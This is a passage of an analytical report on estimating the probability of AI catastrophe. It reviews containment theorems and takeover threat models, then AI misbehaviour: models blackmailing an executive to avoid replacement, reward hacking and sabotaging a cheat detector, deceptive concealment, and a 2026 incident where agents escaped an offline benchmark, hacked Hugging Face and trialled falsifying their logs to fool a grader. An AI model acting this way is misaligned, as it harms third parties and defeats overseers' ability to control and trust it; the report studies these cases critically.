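To apply this result about all programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program on any input and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

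*The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, presented this as proof that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses Turing's theorem to argue that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably. Alfonseca extended the conclusion to machines only as intelligent as people, asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan 2021). It isn't, but people still hire pilots and surgeons, which suggests that we don't normally need control in all circumstances.

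### One checker for every program

Two claims are easy to confuse here:

*No checker gives the right answer about every program.*

*There is a program about which no checker gives the right answer.*

Turing and Rice proved claims of the first kind. The second is false because any particular program is either harmful or harmless, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right about it. The difficulty is finding out which checker is right, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out doing so for a given program.

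*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, argues by analogy with mathematics that we can predict what some programs will do even though no procedure can do this for every program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved much more useful programs correct, including an operating system.

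Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, which is why they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program. But an AI that can run any program may be likely to run only some of them. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, and we can still predict a good deal about what people do. CSER argues that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that the AI wouldn't need to run them because the problems we want solved are not arbitrary.

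The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the controller to let every harmless program run. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a controller that blocks everything it can't prove harmless. Such a controller would never let a harmful program through, but it would wrongly block some harmless ones. Whether any useful AI would get past it is a practical question. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". This matters a lot for anyone estimating a probability, since an error rate of one in a trillion is also positive. The title of another paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), draws the same distinction for language models that invent facts.

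### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and propose that developers build AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever they have made. They focus on systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network halts because a single pass through it takes a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication.

Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has written a judge, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If the network's input is L bits long, a computer could in principle determine whether the network always behaves acceptably by trying all 2^L inputs and having the judge check every output. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^8,000 possible versions, or about 10^2,408. Melo and colleagues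 give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, which a prompt of ten characters already reaches. They suggest that one could check whole regions of similar inputs together, but they don't demonstrate this for a large language model.

Their less demanding proposal is to run the judge on each output as the network produces it, and to substitute a harmless default for any output the judge rejects. This works without anyone understanding the network, but it shifts the difficulty to the judge. If the AI writes software, for example, the judge has to assess programs, so Rice's theorem applies again. The judge would have to reject any software it couldn't prove harmless.

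A company can turn a language model into an agent by calling it in a loop, which may never end even though each call does. Developers can restore the guarantee of halting by limiting the number of steps, but a judge that examines one output at a time could still approve a hundred steps that do harm only in combination. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes it possible in principle to decide whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned. Someone could use the same methods to build a provably misaligned system.

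### Are large trained networks checkable?

Engineers who prove an operating system correct usually write it with the proof in mind. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour this way, because training sets the parameters. But a trained network is still one particular program with a known structure. Even if nobody understands it, it isn't arbitrary in the sense of Rice's theorem, so the theorem doesn't forbid every proof about it. Some people infer that it does, and Melo and colleagues come close to this when they contrast their approach with aligning an arbitrary AI afterwards, though by their own argument a single pass through a trained network is decidable.

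Still, removing a proof of impossibility doesn't supply a method. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification has so far worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and they doubt that it could handle a machine that takes in the state of the world. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues report no experiments and leave language models to future work. CSER warns that complex programs may have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

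Alfonseca and colleagues support their pessimism with busy beavers. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs of a given size on a very simple machine. When they wrote, nobody had managed to prove that about 40 programs with only five internal states never halt. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, although no single procedure can settle every size. It took decades, which shows how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. But a search for a busy beaver has to deal with every program of a given size, including the hardest to analyze, whereas a developer can try to avoid those.

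### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are about learning and search. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) covers algorithms that search for the best of many options, such as the cheapest design for a part. It proves that any two such algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, not counting repeat tries of the same option. For example, when the goal is to find the highest point, an algorithm that always moves downhill does as well on average as one that moves uphill.

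Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples, and a lamp with two switches is enough to illustrate them. Someone has seen what the lamp does in three of the four possible positions and has to predict the fourth:

| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | Lamp, as observed | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | off | off |
| up | down | on | on | on |
| down | up | on | on | on |
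| up | up | not yet seen | off | on |

The lamp could respond to the four positions in 2^4 = 16 ways, and the three observations rule out all but two, wirings A and B. A learner that predicts "off" for the fourth position is right if the lamp has wiring A and wrong if it has wiring B, and the reverse is true of a learner that predicts "on", so every learner has an average accuracy of 50% over the two wirings.

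Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general rule. With n inputs, k possible labels and the labels of m inputs already known, k^(n−m) functions fit, and equal numbers of them assign each label to any given new input. In their example, with 19 inputs and 19 labels, the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. That leaves 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion. Some send 0 to 0, as most people would guess, but just as many send it to 9, including a cubic formula.

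In a real house, the person would do much better than a coin toss. Electricians normally wire a staircase so that either switch changes the lamp, which is wiring A. The theorem remains true, but it gives both wirings equal weight, which doesn't match real houses. Wolpert and Macready likewise show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it is used on.

Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all problems in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms do equally well on average if and only if shuffling the scores among the options of any problem in the set always produces a problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. On a map of real hills, for example, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would remove that similarity.

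For learning, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it because they tend to learn simple functions. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) adds that the original no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies once we know that the data are unevenly distributed. How many training examples suffice then depends on how concentrated the data are, and can be far fewer than the number of conceivable inputs.

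Ebtekar and colleagues object that experience alone can't justify this confidence. They imagine a population of creatures, each of which computes some function of 19 numbers and dies if it gets the day's number wrong. If the population contains every function equally often, creatures that survive three days have no better than a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth. Selection improves later performance only if some functions were more common than others at the start. This is a serious philosophical problem, but it applies equally to predicting that the sun will rise, so it gives no special reason to distrust forecasts about AI.

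Using the no-free-lunch theorems to predict what an AI will want would require weighting all possibilities equally, as a counting argument about goals does.

### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, a network with one layer of internal units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. This does not justify optimism that a large enough network will learn to behave as its developers want, even if somebody could in principle describe that behaviour as a function.

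The theorem shows only that some setting of the parameters gives roughly the desired function. The network might have to be impractically wide, and training might never reach that setting. Even training that fits the data perfectly can produce the wrong function. For example, a small network can represent both wirings of the lamp, and both fit the three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a learner able to represent anything can do well on its training data, but that its success on new data depends on whether it tends to pick functions that suit the problem. A large enough network can also approximate the behaviour of a schemer, so the theorem supports alarm and reassurance equally.

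Melo and colleagues' work could encourage a similar mistake. They show that, given a suitable judge, there are infinitely many provably aligned AIs. Some of these may be useless, such as a system that ignores every question and returns the same approved answer.

### When a choice is constrained

We can't tell from a theorem about a whole class whether a member that somebody picked for its properties is typical of the class, unless something constrains the choice. A firm that makes calculators can pick a program it has proved correct, even though no procedure can sort all programs into correct and incorrect ones. But attackers choose the programs that antivirus software has to examine. They can run the scanner on their own code and keep changing the code until the scanner misses it, much as Turing's contrary program exploits its checker.

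AI developers could lose some of their freedom to choose as well. They might be unable to tell a safe network from a schemer that knows how they test, or customers might insist on an agent that runs any code they give it. Anyone applying the general results to a project would have to show that the project faces such a constraint.

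## What single observed cases show

Developers and researchers have published many cases of AI systems that cheated, lied or broke rules. Such a case is better evidence than a formula for an imaginary agent, because somebody built the system and recorded what it did. How much one can infer about other projects depends on how the system came to behave that way:

- *Installed*: the experimenters gave the system the trait on purpose, by training or by instruction. This shows that the system can have the trait, but the experimenters decided how often it would appear.
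- *Elicited*: nobody trained the system to misbehave, but the experimenters constructed a situation that invited it to. They can measure how often it misbehaves in that situation, but not how often people will put it in one like that.
- *Arisen*: the trait appeared during ordinary development, although nobody was trying to produce it. Real development processes then have some probability above zero of producing it, but one case can't show how far above.

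Even a case in which a trait arose without researchers installing it can mislead, because people publish the striking cases and say little about the thousands of runs in which nothing happened. Some experiments include both kinds of trait, because researchers install one and then discover another that they hadn't put there.

### Evolution and ice cream

The case that people argue about most is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing how selection or training shaped a mind does little to help predict what it will want in other circumstances. It would have been very hard to predict that people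 would like sucralose, or peacocks giant colourful tails. By analogy, they argue, we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution and gradient descent work on different things. They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay opens by remarking that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. Evolution is therefore more like training an algorithm that then trains a network, and nobody would be surprised if that network picked up odd habits. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had made a similar point about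 how abilities develop. The animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, but all of that learning is lost when they die, and reproduction then shifts the balance of traits slightly.

Barnett and colleagues think that how people learn during their lives is a closer parallel. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will almost certainly come to think so too, so upbringing does produce the intended values. The example is less comforting than they intend, because many people break the rules they grew up with when they would benefit and nobody is watching.

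Yudkowsky and Soares recognize that evolution and AI training differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, attributes human love and friendship to features of our evolution that gradient descent lacks. Our ancestors had to cooperate and compete in bands of hunter-gatherers, whereas AIs learn from artificial tasks and from text that humans wrote. On this view, the differences make kind AIs less likely. The view is consistent, but it limits what we can learn about AIs from evolution. If the results depend so heavily on the details of the process, one needs to study the details of AI training, and the example of the peacock's tail helps little with that.

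Other critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding. A breeder chooses the traits, watches the animals and can keep selecting as circumstances change. Dogs bred for friendliness are mostly friendly. But no breeder has yet dealt with an animal cleverer than the breeder, which is the situation the book is about.

How much one case from a different process should change someone's mind about AI training depends on how likely that process is to bear on training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, processes that select for behaviour produce agents with mismatched goals 90% of the time, and on the second they do so 10% of the time. Human evolution produced a mismatch. If evolution and AI training are two draws from the same population, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. If there is only a 20%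 chance that evolution has any bearing on training, and the case is otherwise uninformative, it rises to 58% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%). Further examples from evolution, such as sucralose and peacocks, don't add much because they come from the same process as the ice cream example.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer hardly any evidence from trained networks. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of case, including ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, a Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and thoroughly human, so they don't support a theory that AIs have alien drives. One reader replied that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, simply by being selfish. That seems right, so the failings could be dangerous even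 if they are human. But a list compiled by looking for bad behaviour can't show how common that behaviour is.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level even after researchers had moved the coin. The agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities in the new situation and used them to pursue the wrong goal. AI training produced this agent, so nobody has to argue about whether the process resembles AI training.

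Langosco and colleagues didn't install the goal of going right, since they never rewarded it separately. But they trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. The experiment shows what can happen under those conditions, but not how often commercial systems are trained under similar ones.

In a variation on the experiment, the researchers put the coin in a random place in only about 2% of the training levels, and the agent mostly learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many peculiar rules would have fitted both the ordinary and the altered levels just as well, so someone who predicted the agent's behavior by counting the rules that fit would have expected it to learn one of those. The intended rule, which the agent mostly learned instead, was presumably much simpler than most of them.

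The remedy took only a small change to the data because the researchers knew what to vary. A company that trains an assistant on users' approval may not have noticed which two things always occur together in its data, and it can't separate them until it does. The two results make forecasting harder in opposite ways, because training that looks flawless can produce the wrong goal, and a tiny change in the data can be enough to prevent it.

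### Training on bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model in one narrow fault made it misbehave much more widely. They took GPT-4o, which already behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with a hidden security hole. On a set of eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, about 20% of its answers were then misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For instance, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave advice that could kill the person asking.

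The experiment is valuable because of its control, in which the code had the same security holes but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't make the model malicious, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The cause seems to have been what the examples implied about the character of whoever was answering.

Other researchers soon found the same effect with other training data and in other models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. (Edward Turner did not work on the theorems about power.) Even a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, showed the effect. Researchers at OpenAI traced it to internal features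 that resemble a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse it. *Nature* published a version of the original study in January 2026.

These replications establish quite firmly that if a model is trained on this sort of data, it often behaves badly in other ways too. They don't show how likely a company is to train on such data. No company would deliberately train its flagship product on 6,000 examples of sabotage and nothing else. The 20% figure also comes from questions the researchers selected because they showed the effect well, and a wider set chosen in advance gave a lower rate. Still, the result makes accidents more worrying, because a developer who overlooks some bad examples might expect a model with one bad habit but could get one that behaves badly in other ways as well.

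### Cheating that spreads

In ordinary training, language models learn to reward hack, which means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as by rewriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Learning this could affect them in the same way that training on bad code affected the models Betley and colleagues studied.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about some ways to cheat, mainly by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that they knew allowed those cheats, taken from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same time. When the researchers asked it to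 work on a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs.

Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with the class on computer security, much of the training's effect depended on what the behaviour implied.

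This comes closer to a case that arose on its own than anything Betley and colleagues did, because the tasks were real and nobody rewarded the model for sabotage. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks. A normal project does neither on purpose, so the 12% figure doesn't carry over to commercial systems. A project could still set off the same mechanism by accident, because a model can read about cheating in its training text and developers can overlook a vulnerable task.

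### The staged blackmail

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 finished models from several companies in invented workplaces, without retraining them. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a firm's email reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models didn't blackmail him when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's.

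These are rates for one scene, which the researchers had kept adjusting. They wrote that they had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, and that they knew of no such case in real use. Suppose a model blackmails people in 80% of such situations. If one in a million real uses is like this, the situation would lead to 0.8 blackmail attempts per million uses, but if one in a thousand is, it would lead to 800. Running the experiment another 10,000 times would make the 80% figure more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range between 0.8 and 800, because that depends on how often the situation occurs in real use.

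Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This may be because models behave worse when they take a situation to be real, or because the runs in which the story seemed most convincing differed in other ways.

### Apes, horses and language models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute say they think much of this work repeats a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach language to apes. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, whether or not the system behaves well in training first. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

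A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers recorded such feats without working out how often two signs would make sense together by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace had hoped Nim would learn to talk, but the recordings showed the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his most famous sentence, which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, had likewise been responding to his trainer's breathing.

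Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. According to a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat this story rarely add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the model got.

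Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing or weak controls. In one study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This result is consistent with the simpler hypothesis that models follow instructions. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games against a strong chess program, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as frequent hacking. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just be bad chess.

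Their third complaint is that nobody has set out what would count as evidence of scheming, so people can accept a menacing story in place of a theory. If someone tells a model to finish its maths problems at all costs and also to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working, the result sounds like a machine fighting for its life. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also that another is better, may waver in the same way, but nobody would find that frightening.

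Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", because a language model can play many roles, as an actor can, and a role doesn't show what the actor wants. This seems right as an objection to inferring final goals, but it is less reassuring about harm. A model that plays a blackmailer while it has access to a real mailbox sends real emails, whether or not it has a blackmailer's goals.

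Part of the researchers' reply is already in their papers. In one study, a model traded shares on an insider's tip and then concealed this from its manager. The paper presented the result as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in practice. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader defended such work, arguing that people dismiss demonstrations as artificial when their purpose is to show that something is plausible. The blackmail study also had the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and its supplementary material describes how the scenario put pressure on the models.

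This defence works for papers that claim only that a behaviour is possible. An artificial scenario can refute the belief that a well-behaved chatbot would never blackmail anybody. It doesn't justify the claim that leading models "readily engage in such behaviours", which Summerfield and colleagues quote from another paper's abstract. "Readily" is about frequency, and the models in that paper had been told to achieve their goal "at all costs". Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system can do something, from propensity, which is its tendency to try. Many of the experiments they review are decent evidence of capability, but readers have taken them as evidence of propensity.

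### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unstaged incident occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, each of which gives an agent a program with a known weakness that the agent must use to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people.

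Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate bad behaviour.

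METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness. Most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found interest in the scorer in 97, and classed it as the main motive of about 60. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and warns that the AI agents it used for the analysis were often unreliable. Early accounts got the agents' motive partly wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

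The agents gained nothing from this effort because the check they expected didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at whether the data was right. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the effort a failed attempt to reason about the grader.

In this report's terms, this is an arisen case, though the test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. It shows that a leading company's ordinary methods can produce agents that break into a stranger's computers without any human telling them to, and without a contrived scenario like the one about a firm and an adulterous executive.

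The number of agents that attacked is much less informative than it looks about how often projects produce such agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. Their decisions also weren't independent, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and they were reading one another's messages, so the attack is closer to one observation than to 700.

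### A goal, a habit or a faulty test?

There is a good case for blaming the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had very large reasoning budgets and few safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

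A faulty test explains why the agents got stuck, but not why they went on to carry out an attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical but carried on. A few refused to take part. Customers will also unknowingly give agents impossible tasks, so an agent that behaves well only when its task has a solution isn't safe to sell.

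OpenAI's evidence from training suggests that the agents learned this behaviour. The first message that an agent left for others dates from 12 May, during a training run nearly two months before the July tests. In a run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication and attempts to probe systems beyond the task both became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI says that training reinforced the probing, and thinks that the communication began when agents carried over what they had learned from tasks where they were meant to work together. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

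OpenAI is investigating itself, with monitoring tools that it improved after it knew what to look for. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to study whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, work that might take weeks or months. Until somebody does this, the habit is the best-supported explanation, but it depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

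Armstrong's rough test for a goal is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from different starting positions. This test suggests that the agents also had a misaligned goal. Agents with hundreds of different tasks all worked towards a passing score, and when one route failed they tried others. To that extent they had a goal, though not the one OpenAI intended.

Passing was less clearly their final goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. One wrote that this sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were probably near zero already. Others had doubts about an action but took it once another agent had posted permission. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help and would not have needed permission. The behaviour looks more like a mixture of learned tendencies (keep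 trying, look for loopholes, cooperate with other agents) than the single fixed aim of a paperclip maximiser.

There is also little sign that the agents were scheming, in the sense of behaving well in training so that they could pursue other goals later. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small trials of this. But wherever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, and they made little effort to hide their reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about July's agents but less so about later ones, because a technique that fools a scorer could also mislead a human who reads the same records.

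Further experiments might distinguish a habit from a goal. Researchers could tell the agents truthfully that the scorer makes no such check and see whether they stop, or give them solvable tasks and see whether they still look for loopholes. METR couldn't run these experiments on the research model because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers can't use it either.

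## Estimating the probability for a real project

The attack on Hugging Face is one event at one company, and it can't by itself supply a probability for another project. Anyone who wants such a probability has to answer five questions:

1. What kind of system will the developers build?
2. What goals and habits will training give it?
3. Which of the bad ones will testing catch?
4. What will the company release, and with what safeguards?
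5. How often will the released system act badly?

The following calculation uses invented numbers to estimate a project's risk without counting possible goals. Suppose a company is certain to build an agent, training has a 20% chance of giving it a harmful tendency, and tests miss such a tendency 10% of the time. If the company releases whatever passes, the chance that it releases a harmful agent is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If a harmful agent acts on its tendency once in 100,000 uses, and customers use it a million times a month, it will do harm about ten times a month.

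One also has to define a bad outcome. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. If such small flaws count, the probability that a project builds a misaligned system may be close to 100%, but that would be no reason to worry.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A good model for such an estimate comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written two years before his report on scheming. It covers the risk that AI systems permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. The systems in question outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

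| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
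| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He added that he would probably raise the result by a percentage point or two to allow for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith bases the 40% for the third premise on how people develop AI, and the orthogonality thesis is not among the premises. He is pessimistic because developers using methods like today's select systems by their measurable behaviour and don't directly control the systems' objectives. But he also thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems unless the system actively deceived its testers.

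The 5% is the risk for the whole world over about 50 years, not for any one company. It includes the chance that nobody builds such a system, which doesn't apply to a company already building one. With the first two premises set to 100%, the other four give about 10%. This is still a risk for the whole world, because the fourth premise requires only that *some* released systems do the damage, and anyone could have built them. If 20 projects each had an independent 1% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one did so would be 18%.

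Each probability assumes the earlier premises. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is fine for disputing them one at a time, but multiplying the probabilities of those claims would be a mistake. Suppose for simplicity that no premise can be true unless all the earlier ones are. The unconditional probabilities are then the figures in the last column, and their product is about 0.003%, nearly 2,000 times too low.

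### Can multiplying understate the risk?

Yudkowsky has warned of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into many steps. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and describes how it could affect his own estimate.

When people judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. To judge the fifth premise, they have to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage even though everybody wanted to prevent it. If they picture today's world instead, they will probably choose too low a number. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the product of the probabilities. If someone splits a step that is certain into five parts and cautiously gives each 95%, the probability of the whole step drops to 77%.

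The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, researchers might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, if the individual numbers are right.

As a check, Carlsmith reformulated the argument with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gives this result little weight, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also notes that a short argument can hide steps. Someone who directly guesses a 50% chance of AI takeover may forget how many things would have to go wrong together.

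The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The chain is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. A critic who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has to give at least one premise a far lower probability than Carlsmith does, and can then say which one and why.

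### Testing and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

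Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. If the same training produced both changes, then the model's goals and abilities did form together, but it developed a worse habit as it became more capable.

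The decision shows that the models a company trains can differ from the ones its customers get. How much testing helps depends on how accurate the tests are and how often training produces harmful models. Suppose again that training gives a model a harmful tendency 20% of the time, and that tests catch 90% of the harmful models and wrongly reject 5% of the harmless ones. Of every 100 models, two harmful and 76 harmless ones pass, so 2.6% of those that pass are harmful. If training produced harmful models 90% of the time, nine harmful and 9.5 harmless ones would pass the same tests, so a company that kept retraining until a model passed would release a harmful one nearly half the time.

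According to Digital Trends, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the problem and continue refining the model. If it finds and removes the cause, the next version should be safer. If it only adjusts the model until it passes the same tests, passing them will be weaker evidence of safety than before, because the model will have been fitted to those tests. Developers can partly avoid this by holding back some tests until the end.

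Tests before release also come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, introduced for GPT-6 Astra (released in early September), that could block internal use as well as release. An estimate for a project therefore has to include the time before release, when fewer people use the system but it may have fewer safeguards.

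### Models that recognise tests

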